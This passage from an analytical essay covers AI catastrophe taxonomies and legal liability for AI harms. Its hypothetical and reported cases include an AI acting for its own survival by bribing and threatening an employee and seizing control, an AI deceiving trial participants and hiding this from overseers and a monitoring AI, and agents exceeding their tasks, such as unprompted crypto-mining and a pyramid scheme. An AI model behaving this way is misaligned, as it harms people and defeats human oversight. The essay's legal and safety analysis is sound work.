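Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy includes the AI's own intent. It covers only omnicide, meaning events in which all or almost all humans are killed. An omnicide is unintentional if no intent to kill lay behind it. Otherwise, the taxonomy classifies it by whether the intent came from states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself.

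If a scenario fits more than one category, it goes into the one that comes first in the order just given. Suppose a government orders an AI system to wipe out a rebellious province, and the system, which has plans of its own, goes on to kill everyone. The government and the AI both meant to kill, so the case belongs under states. Because AI comes last, a government or company can't move a case into the AI category by showing that the system wanted the deaths too.

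Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional even if the original intent was to kill only some people. They borrow the doctrine of transferred intent from homicide law, under which someone who shoots at one person and kills another can still be guilty of murder.

Their scenario for states relies on this doctrine. Armies hand control of their drones to AI and program in "red lines" that trigger automatic attacks. Each counterattack crosses another red line, and leaders who try to stop the process look weak to voters. The war eventually kills almost everyone, although no government wanted that. The doctrine usually concerns a single act that harms the wrong victim, so applying it to a long chain of retaliation is a stretch. But doing so is reasonable in a classification, because otherwise a war that got out of hand would count as an accident.

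In the scenario for institutions, robotics companies with their own fleets of machines fight governments. One company releases a deadly pathogen and withholds the vaccine to bargain with, but the bargaining fails. In the scenario for individuals, people who want humanity to die out practise their attack in simulations until they have removed the points where it could fail.

A case of transferred intent can be classified differently in the two schemes. Suppose someone uses AI to design a germ to murder one business rival, and the germ spreads and kills nearly everybody. This is intentional omnicide by an individual in the omnicide taxonomy, but it is Type 2 in the tree because the murderer expected no major impact on society.

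Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because they think killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. They also offer no remedies, because any remedy gives somebody the power to prevent omnicide, and they consider who should have that power a political question beyond their paper. A more serious omission for anyone assigning blame is that the taxonomy doesn't subdivide unintentional cases, so a company that made an honest mistake goes into the same category as one that expected a disaster and went ahead.

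### Two scenarios about robots

In the unintentional scenario, humanoid robots become common from 2027. People make friends with them, and more and more jurisdictions give them legal rights. By 2030, robots are joining the workforce as legal persons. They soon become the main producers and consumers, and humans become a minority of voters. Solar panels replace crops on farmland because they are more profitable, so people go hungry. Some protest violently, and the machines kill them "as pests". Most of the others starve or die from other side effects of the machine economy.

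In the scenario for AI intent, a taboo allows artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at all essential economic work, to affect only people who have consented. Narrower systems operate freely. One of these, which produces social media content, has learned to seek its own survival by imitating people. To keep humans from shutting it off, it uses a robot to bribe and frighten an employee of an AGI company into handing over the company's code. With the AGI's help, it takes over the internet and many of the world's robots. A war between people who accept the new rulers and people who reject them kills a large part of humanity. The AI systems then build an economy that doesn't need humans, and harvest the survivors as building material and fuel.

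It is doubtful that the first scenario is unintentional. The robots kill the protesters on purpose, and under the transferred-intent rule an intent to kill a few people is enough if almost everyone dies as a result. Critch and Tsimerman could reply that the starvation had a different cause, since the farms were already disappearing. But the killings also put down an attempt to regain control. Robots that are more intelligent than people must also know that people without food will die. Under the *Model Penal Code*, that would be knowledge, the second-highest degree of culpability, so the scenario is unintentional only if intent means purpose.

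The second scenario is easier to accept in its current category. Turning living people into fuel requires killing them, so their deaths are a means to the AI's end rather than a side effect. But the humans who fought for the AI rulers also meant to kill. If the final extermination counts as a result of their war, the first-match rule puts the case under states, institutions or individuals. It seems better to treat the harvest as a separate decision by the AI systems, but the rule has no criterion for separating one event from another.

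The AI category also leaves out what people contributed. An employee handed over the code, and a robotics company had supplied the social media system with a fleet at a discount for publicity. Critch and Tsimerman say their scenarios cover who, if anyone, is "primarily responsible", but the party that intended the deaths may not be the only one that should be held responsible for them.

### The two schemes compared

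| | Six-type tree | Omnicide taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Any societal-scale harm from AI | The killing of all or almost all humans |
| First question | Is a unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Was there an intent to kill? |
| Whose state of mind counts | The creators' | Anyone's, including the AI's |
| Creators who expected a substantial risk but meant no harm | Type 4 | Grouped with all other unintentional cases |
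| An AI system that turns on people | Depends on the creators | AI intent, unless a human intent to kill also lay behind the deaths |
| Basis of the scheme | Accountability, according to Critch and Russell; the presence or absence of an intent to harm, according to Critch and Tsimerman | Who, if anyone, intended to kill |

The later description of the tree is too narrow, because only one of the tree's five questions is about whether anyone intended harm, and many cases get a type before reaching it. Critch and Tsimerman add that the tree doesn't cover whether humans were involved in causing the catastrophe, or how many, which is mostly right. One question is whether the creators form a unified group, but it presupposes that there are human creators.

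Using the schemes together would give a fuller answer. In the second robot scenario, the omnicide taxonomy classifies the AI as the killer, and an analyst can then apply the tree to the company that built the AI.

### Crimes without a guilty mind

Most serious crimes require both a criminal act and a guilty mind. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers what happens when an AI agent plans a crime and hires people online to do the physical work. Agents can already hire people for small jobs through the website RentAHuman, where one agent advertised for somebody to bring its user a cold Pepsi in Barcelona.

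In Krook's first scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and organise its meetings. The user, who is shocked to find out, didn't intend a crime, and neither did the developer. The people the agent hired may not have known they were helping with one, and the law doesn't recognise the agent as having a mind.

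English law has long dealt with people who unknowingly carry out someone else's crime. In an old case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she, not knowing it was poisoned, passed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder and his wife was not. The law treats the unknowing helper as an instrument and looks for the person who used them. This works less well when a machine is using them. An AI agent could also divide a terrorist attack into legal errands, such as buying fertiliser, renting storage space and getting tickets to a sports match, and give each to a different person.

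Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the Replika app about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied that this was "very wise". Police later arrested Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook thinks a person who gave the same encouragement would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts have held that a few approving words can be enough.

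Krook examines four parties (the user, the agent, the developer and the hired helpers) in five scenarios, which gives 20 combinations. The party is clearly liable in only one, where a user deliberately has an agent commit a crime. In ten others, liability depends on what the party knew or intended, or on negligence. In the remaining nine, the party isn't liable.

These figures make the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine combinations involve the AI agent, which can't be liable under current law. That leaves four of the 15 combinations that involve people. The helpers could be liable in every scenario if they knew what they were doing. If they didn't, the gap remains in the pyramid scheme, and it could be common when agents from several companies direct one another.

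### Is there really a gap?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard rejects Matthias's claim that learning machines can leave nobody responsible. He argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can extend to new kinds of technology. Holding someone responsible can mean seeing an act as reflecting their character, asking them for reasons, or imposing demands and penalties on them. If one of these makes no sense in a particular case, another still may.

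The reply is strongest where people mainly want an explanation and a repair. The developer of the pyramid-scheme agent can explain how it was trained, correct it and perhaps return the victims' money, even if the developer isn't to blame. The reply is weaker where people want to punish a culprit. Correcting a machine also isn't the same as holding it responsible, just as an engineer who fixes a lift doesn't hold the lift responsible for getting stuck.

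The gap should also shrink as people learn what agents do. Krook cites an agent at Alibaba that started mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked. A user who has read about several such cases will find it harder to claim that the next one was unforeseeable. Krook accepts that negligence will cover more cases as the risks become common knowledge, and proposes strict liability for users and helpers who take such risks.

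Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal by researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that draws on medieval English animal law. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held accountable for them, which avoids the question of whether a machine has a mind. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, and a system that controls a self-driving car is like a pit bull. The second is more dangerous, but both have owners who can be made to pay. Freely copied, low-risk models are like foxes, which people mostly tolerate. Dangerous systems with no accountable owner are like wolves, which medieval England tried to exterminate.

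Farrar cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario. But OpenAI was running the agents in that attack, and California is suing it over them, so they were more like pit bulls that got out but still had an owner. The wolf category fits better if an agent pays for its own computing, copies itself and outlasts whoever started it.

### Making AI answer in its own name

Some legal scholars would make the AI itself answerable. Krook reviews several proposals, including one to treat AI agents like human agents, with the legal capacity to act for their users and sign contracts. O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on AI agents directly and have developers build them to obey the law. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein would group all of a user's agents into an "A-corp", a kind of corporation that could own money, make contracts and be fined into bankruptcy.

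Krook doubts that anyone can punish an AI. A user can replace a punished copy by opening a new chat, while punishing the whole model also affects copies that did nothing wrong. An AI has no body to imprison and, in Krook's view, feels no guilt.

An AI system's lack of guilt doesn't show that penalties can't influence it, because companies don't feel guilt either, and fines still influence them. An AI agent that needs money for its plans might also try to avoid fines. Legal duties placed directly on AI systems are useful even without punishment, since they give developers a standard to build to. The problem of copies is more serious. The A-corp partly solves it by making one pool of money liable for what all the copies do, but then the penalty works mainly because a human owner stands to lose that money.

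### The Delaware proposal

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, is considering a trial of something similar. An AI agent would manage the proposed "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. The company could own property and be sued in its own name, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and the AI executive John Nay argue that this would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach".

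Making the AI system the responsible party may protect the people behind it. Zeberkiewicz, a supporter of the plan, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that the incentive to take part is a liability shield like that of any limited liability company, whose owners don't automatically owe its debts. Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

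The economic objection is that AI companies would be very cheap to create. Suppose a business with $10 million in assets causes an accident that costs $6 million. The victims can recover everything, but if the owner had split the business into 100 AI companies with $100,000 each, the victims of one company might recover only $100,000. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes this argument in an abstract published on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). Zucca adds that many of these companies would run on the same model, so one defect could make all of them cause harm at once. Spreading the risk across companies would then offer little protection.

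Delaware's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would make it hard to create hundreds of thinly funded AI companies during its 30-month trial. A committee would have to approve each test, and the applicant would have to show that both it and the AI company had adequate capital. The applicant would remain subject to criminal law and to civil damages for its own acts, and would need to be able to shut the agent down. The danger would be greater if Delaware later let anyone form such a company without approval.

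*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the bill would also exempt many of the records that companies give regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law. Journalists and victims would then find it harder to question whoever was behind the company. As of November 19, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature. In October, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

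*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) opposes AI personhood altogether. Hoel and Aguirre argue that granting AI almost any rights, including allowing companies run only by machines, would lead towards a loss of human power, much as robot rights do in the unintentional omnicide scenario. They want human control of AI systems, a register of those systems, and decisions that a court can read, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability. The register and the readable decisions would be useful even to people who don't accept the slippery-slope argument, because they help investigators trace an agent's acts to a person.

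### Laws against AI personhood

At least four US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to FastDemocracy, Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code.

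Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The bill seems not to have become law, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that Maynard hoped to bring back some of his AI proposals. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would deny AI systems personhood and declare them "nonsentient".

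The Regulatory Review article objects that these laws permanently settle a question that science has not settled, and suggests that they expire after ten years unless lawmakers renew them. Temporary laws would still stop companies from shifting liability onto their software, which is the best reason to have them. Lawmakers can pass them without deciding whether machines are conscious, because legal personhood doesn't depend on consciousness, as corporations show.

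Refusing personhood to AI keeps legal responsibility with people, but it doesn't determine which of them should be held responsible. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky legislator, is planning a bill that goes a little further. It would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability. Someone who deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime could then not escape liability by blaming the agent, although Krook thinks such a user is already liable. The bill would do little about the pyramid scheme, where prosecutors would still have to prove what the user, the developer or the helpers knew.

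## Which of these harms can liability law reach?

Unless a law makes AI systems legal persons, victims of an AI catastrophe can sue only people and organisations. Whether they win depends on what they have to prove. In the United States, most such claims fall under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which state courts have developed case by case.

### The forms of liability

Negligence is the usual starting point. The victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a kind of harm the defendant could have foreseen. One well-known test of reasonable care compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose the company behind the AI tutor could have spent $2 million on testing how pupils did without it, and thereby removed a 5% chance of a $100 million harm. The expected benefit is 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million, so skipping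 the testing was careless, but it would have been reasonable if the testing had cost $8 million.

Product liability focuses on a company's product rather than its conduct. The victim must show a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. Even a careful company can in principle be liable, but many US courts call a design defective only if a safer and reasonable alternative existed, which comes close to asking whether the company was careful. Whether software counts as a product is also unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

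Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, people must pay for the injuries they cause even if they were careful and there was no defect. The doctrine covers uncommon activities that can create large risks for others even when people take care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, both of which carry strict liability. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), another law professor, Ryan Calo, predicts that courts are unlikely to apply the doctrine to AI under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Much depends on how the activity is defined, because using a chatbot is common but only a few companies train the most capable models.

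A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as the use of a river. Officials can bring the claim without finding individual victims, and a court can order the defendant to repair the damage as well as stop. Public nuisance is California's main claim against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

Punitive damages are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant and deter others. They usually require malice or recklessness, which victims of AI harm will rarely be able to prove, as Weil notes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024).

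An employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A similar rule could make it easier for victims of AI agents to win compensation, if the law treated those systems as agents of the companies that use them. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) endorses the legal scholar Deborah DeMott's argument against treating them that way. DeMott regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", however independently it operates. On that view, a victim must find something wrong with the tool or with how somebody built or used it.

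Courts can treat an AI system's output as the company's own. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 German ruling that held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves.

### Which types are within reach?

| Form of liability | What the victim must show | Types it reaches best |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness caused a foreseeable kind of harm | 4; also 2 and 3 if reasonable care would have revealed the danger |
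| Product liability | A defect caused the harm | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The dangerous activity caused the harm | 4; also 2 and 3 if outsiders could see the danger |
| Public nuisance | The defendant unreasonably interfered with a public right | 4, and possibly 1 |
| Punitive damages | Malice or recklessness, in addition to another claim | 4 and 5 |

Liability law can reach Type 4 harms most easily because the evidence that puts a case in this category also helps the victims prove their claims. The complaints from X-corp's employees, for example, would help prove that the company was at least negligent.

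Liability for Types 2 and 3 depends more on what a careful company would have discovered. The existing doctrine of strict liability fits some of these cases badly, although it seems the obvious answer when creators are honestly surprised. It typically applies to activities recognized as unusually dangerous, such as using dynamite, and nobody would have put a homework helper for a dozen village schools in that category.

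The complexity of AI systems makes a case harder to prove, but not always by much. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the car's data. This inference works when the failure is obvious to everyone. It would not help people whom the Cynical Email Helper had made distrustful, because each of its emails looked reasonable.

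In Type 5, victims can sue the criminal, but criminals usually can't pay, so victims may sue the builder too. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a bioweapon. Much would depend on whether Meta could have foreseen the misuse. The law has an advantage over the six-type tree because a court can judge the builder and the user separately in one case.

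Type 6 is mostly out of reach because of sovereign immunity. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) expects that even if governments waived it, the threat of paying damages would have little effect on officials, who respond more to political than to economic incentives.

Every type of catastrophe includes some harms that have no remedy because the law doesn't recognise them. Weil gives misinformation and election interference as examples. Negligence law also usually doesn't compensate people for purely financial losses caused by a stranger, so most people who lost work after a banking collapse would have no claim. The pupils in the tutoring story might also fail. In 1976 a California appeals court rejected a claim against a school district by a graduate who could read only at a fifth-grade level. The court saw no workable standard for judging teaching and too many possible causes of a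 pupil's failure to learn. Suing a company over a defective product might be easier than suing a school, but it would still be hard to prove what caused the pupils' failure to learn.

### Why diffused harm is hardest

A victim normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act. When forty companies sell nearly identical AI tutors, each can argue that pupils would have been just as badly off without its product.

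Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't tell whose gun it came from, so the court held both hunters liable unless one could show that the other had done it. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the wrongdoers, who can then try to recover part of it from the others.

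*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) extended this idea to an industry. Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, many from an identical formula, and Sindell couldn't find out which had made her mother's pills. California's supreme court held that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the market, each would owe its market share of the damages unless it proved it couldn't have made those pills. This is called market-share liability.

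Suppose forty tutoring companies of equal size have caused $1 billion of recognised harm, and ten of them have since gone out of business. With joint and several liability, victims could collect the full $1 billion from the remaining thirty, or from any one of them with enough money, so a company with 2.5% of the market might have to pay for all forty. Market-share liability is fairer to the companies because each would owe only its $25 million share, but victims would get only $750 million.

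But *Sindell* dealt with missing evidence. Each injury had one source, and nobody knew which. Regulators who investigated the flash crash had detailed trading records and knew who had done what, but the harm came from how the trades interacted. Market shares might still be a fair approximation for the tutors, because they all did much the same thing, but would make little sense for a fund's selling program, a group of high-frequency traders and a spoofer.

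Both hunters were also careless, and Sindell accused all the drug companies of wrongdoing. But in the production web story, a firm that buys management software to keep up with its rivals has probably done nothing wrong by current standards. Dividing liability among such firms would require a law that made their conduct wrongful or held them liable without fault.

Public nuisance seems more promising when the defendants knew of the danger. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies jointly liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes despite knowing it was hazardous. The state didn't have to show whose paint was in which house, and the companies later settled for $305 million. But Rhode Island's supreme court had rejected a similar case in 2008, partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it did harm. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers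 would find that defence harder to use than one that published the model for anyone to download.

### The laboratory that starts a race

Weil is one of the strongest advocates of liability for AI, but concedes that it can't deal with some kinds of diffuse harm. In Weil's example, a developer publishes information about its model that helps slower laboratories catch up. The leading laboratories then hurry and take less care. Weil thinks it would not be "appropriate or feasible" to make the first developer pay for the harm that follows from the race.

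Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI, under pressure to move faster, releases a system that causes harm. Several independent decisions separate Meta's publication from that harm. A liability rule broad enough to cover Meta would also cover almost anyone who publishes useful research.

The concession seems right, but liability could still slow the race by making each competitor pay for the risk it creates. If OpenAI expected to pay for the extra danger from its haste, it would have less reason to hurry when rivals caught up. A race would then do less damage, even though nobody was held liable for starting it. This works only if companies can pay for the harms they risk, and they can't pay for a catastrophe.

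### When the damage is too great to pay

Suppose a company with $500 billion in assets trains a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe (these figures are invented). The expected loss to society is 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss from lawsuits is 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million, a twentieth of society's. If the catastrophe also destroyed the courts, the company would pay nothing.

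Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk when their AI systems cause smaller harms. If the harm happened in a way that suggests the system could easily have done far more, a court would add punitive damages for that risk.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them, and hides this from its overseers and from another AI monitoring it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost is 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

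That sum makes the company bear the full risk only if a lawsuit like this one is certain to follow. Usually it isn't, so the award has to be larger. Suppose the model with the 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a harm small enough to pay for. The award that makes the company bear the expected loss is then:

(chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe) ÷ chance of a payable harm = (0.001 × $10 trillion) ÷ 0.1 = $100 billion

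A company that faces a 1 in 10 chance of paying $100 billion has an expected cost of $10 billion, which matches the risk it creates. Weil's example does not divide by this probability, so the award would be $10 billion and the company would expect to pay only $1 billion. The formula also assumes that victims always sue and win. If they succeeded only half the time, the award would have to be $200 billion.

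An award of $100 billion would bankrupt most companies, so the original problem partly returns. A firm with $20 billion in assets would expect to lose only $2 billion (0.1 × $20 billion), a fifth of the cost of the risk.

Nobody can measure a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe with much confidence. If the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the right award could be anywhere from $10 billion to $1 trillion. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make one because it has seen how a particular system failed. This is a good reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate, and a single company would bear any error in a jury's award.

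The law is also an obstacle. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. But the award in the clinical trial example is 200 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would satisfy the Constitution, and a legislature can't simply repeal that limit.

The most serious weakness is that a catastrophe may come without a near miss. An AI system that hid its aims until it could do enormous damage would leave courts no earlier failure to punish. If the chance of a payable harm were only 1 in 1,000, the formula would require an award of $10 trillion, which would be as impossible to pay as damages for the catastrophe itself. Weil accepts that the proposal fails if near misses are unlikely.

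Weil's proposal also depends on near misses becoming public, but a company that could owe billions for each one would have a powerful reason to hide them. Victims would notice a disastrous drug trial, but they might not notice an AI escaping from a test environment. The proposal would therefore work much better alongside a legal duty to report incidents.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could pay damages that a company can't afford. Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself would be barred from deploying the system.

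With the invented figures, an insurer would need to charge at least 0.1 × $100 billion = $10 billion to cover the near-miss award. If the developer halved the chance of catastrophe, the award would fall to $50 billion and the premium could fall to $5 billion. So the developer would have a reason to spend up to $5 billion on safety before release, even if its executives believed nothing would go wrong.

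But insurance can't replace liability. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) criticise a California report for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. A liability insurer pays what its customer owes, so if the customer owes victims nothing, the insurer has no reason to charge more for a dangerous model.

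Insurers may not want to sell this coverage. Douglas warns in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that unpredictable failures in opaque models make it harder to apply the legal tests of foreseeability and causation, which insurers need to understand before they can estimate what they might owe. A $100 billion claim would also roughly equal the insured losses from Hurricane Katrina in today's money. The insurance requirement could therefore amount to a ban on the riskiest systems. Weil would probably accept that result, but legislators should make the choice openly and not leave it to insurers.

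The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires US nuclear power companies to buy insurance but limits their liability, so the public bears the risk of damage above the limit. Weil opposes copying this for AI and wants developers to keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes, because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe.

### Objections to relying on lawsuits

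Some critics fear that strict liability would stop useful products. Suppose an AI tool brings society $100 million in benefits, of which its developer earns $20 million, and causes $30 million of harm. Society gains $70 million overall, but the developer would lose $10 million if it had to pay for all the harm, so it would abandon the tool. Weil would subsidise the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of excusing developers from paying for the harm. That is better in theory because it preserves the incentive to make the tool safer, though it relies on governments to choose the right things to subsidise.

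The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that lawsuits are a good way to govern AI. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball grants that users and small businesses with little technical expertise perhaps shouldn't bear all the risk, but compares advocates of liability with earlier tort reformers, who also believed they were doing good. Courts decide cases after the event, so a developer may not know what the law requires until it has lost a case. Ball has proposed that private bodies certify developers, and that certified developers get protection from some claims over their customers' misuse.

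Weil argues that legislatures should resolve the uncertainty by settling the rules in advance, because expecting to pay is what changes a company's behaviour. Strict liability is also simpler for courts than negligence, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Certification would be more predictable for developers, but it could leave some victims of a certified model with nothing, and it gives developers less reason to look for precautions that the certifier hasn't thought of. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) considers combining tort liability, immunity in return for audits and disclosure, and no-fault compensation. If certified companies paid into a compensation fund, it could fix the worst flaw in certification by covering victims who would otherwise get nothing.

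The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued in 2025 for a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. He was concerned that differing state rules would stifle innovation and hurt small developers, and that it was too early to rely on tort law because norms for AI were still forming. Weil (2025) responds to these concerns in *The Case for AI Liability*. Differing state rules are a real problem, but Congress could solve it by passing a single national liability law. Unsettled norms are mainly a problem for negligence, which depends on what counts as reasonable, so they are a reason to prefer strict liability rather than to wait.

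Other critics support liability but not as a substitute for regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) complains that some opponents of regulation have begun to use liability as an argument against it. Marcus is right that companies can face both liability and regulation. Even Weil would use regulation and subsidies to fill the gaps liability leaves. The case for regulation is strongest for harms that come without warning or have no identifiable defendant, because lawsuits do least to prevent those.

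### European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. According to Axios, it will make it easier to seek compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, as long as this is likely.

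These rules should help with injuries from AI in Types 2, 3 and 4, but a manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The directive covers death, physical and medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not unemployment or a general loss of trust. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

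In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims who needed to prove fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims based on fault still depend on each country's law.

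### American proposals

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". But the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Stanciuc also reports Weil's warning, similar to Krook's, that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be liable.

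In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 30, 2026), Weil calls for changes that would make companies liable both for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks. It makes sense to treat these as separate problems, because a law that makes a company pay for a hacked hospital doesn't automatically make it pay for the chance that the same agent could have shut down every hospital in the country.

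Several proposals in Congress address the harm that agents have actually done:

- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, it would cover developers that failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack.
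- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.
- The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability law to AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager* explains that federal and state attorneys general could sue, as could private parties.

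The words "should have known" in the Hawley-Murphy bill matter most for Types 2 and 3, because a developer could no longer avoid responsibility by failing to look. They also allow criminal punishment for something close to negligence, which is unusual for a serious crime. Trahan's draft goes further on compensation. It is closer to the position of Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who encouraged Congress at a Senate hearing in September to adopt strict liability for AI developers (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

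Another Senate draft would make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable if both contributed to a harm, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. It would also treat a deployer that substantially modified or intentionally misused a product as a developer, which would settle much of the uncertainty over who created a misused model. These rules would help when a victim can identify two or three companies, but would do little about an economy-wide harm with thousands of contributors.

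Congress could also narrow liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over tools that professionals such as doctors use, if the developers disclosed how the tools work and where they fail. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, focuses on audits, incident reports and civil penalties. It would also override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The wording of such a provision matters because most tort law is state law. If Congress overrode state lawsuits along with state regulations and put nothing in their place, victims could lose their main route to compensation.

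None of these federal proposals appears to have become law. A 2025 bill in Rhode Island would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who weren't using their systems. California passed a more modest law, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. It stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or that somebody else was responsible. The law therefore removes one of the barriers Nissenbaum described, the computer as scapegoat, but not the problem of many hands.

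## What does sorting by responsibility reveal, and what does it hide?

A victim who sues over an AI system usually needs evidence of what went wrong in the system and what the people behind it knew. Mechanism-based schemes cover what went wrong, while the six-type tree mostly covers what the creators expected or wanted, so each leaves out part of what the victim needs to show.

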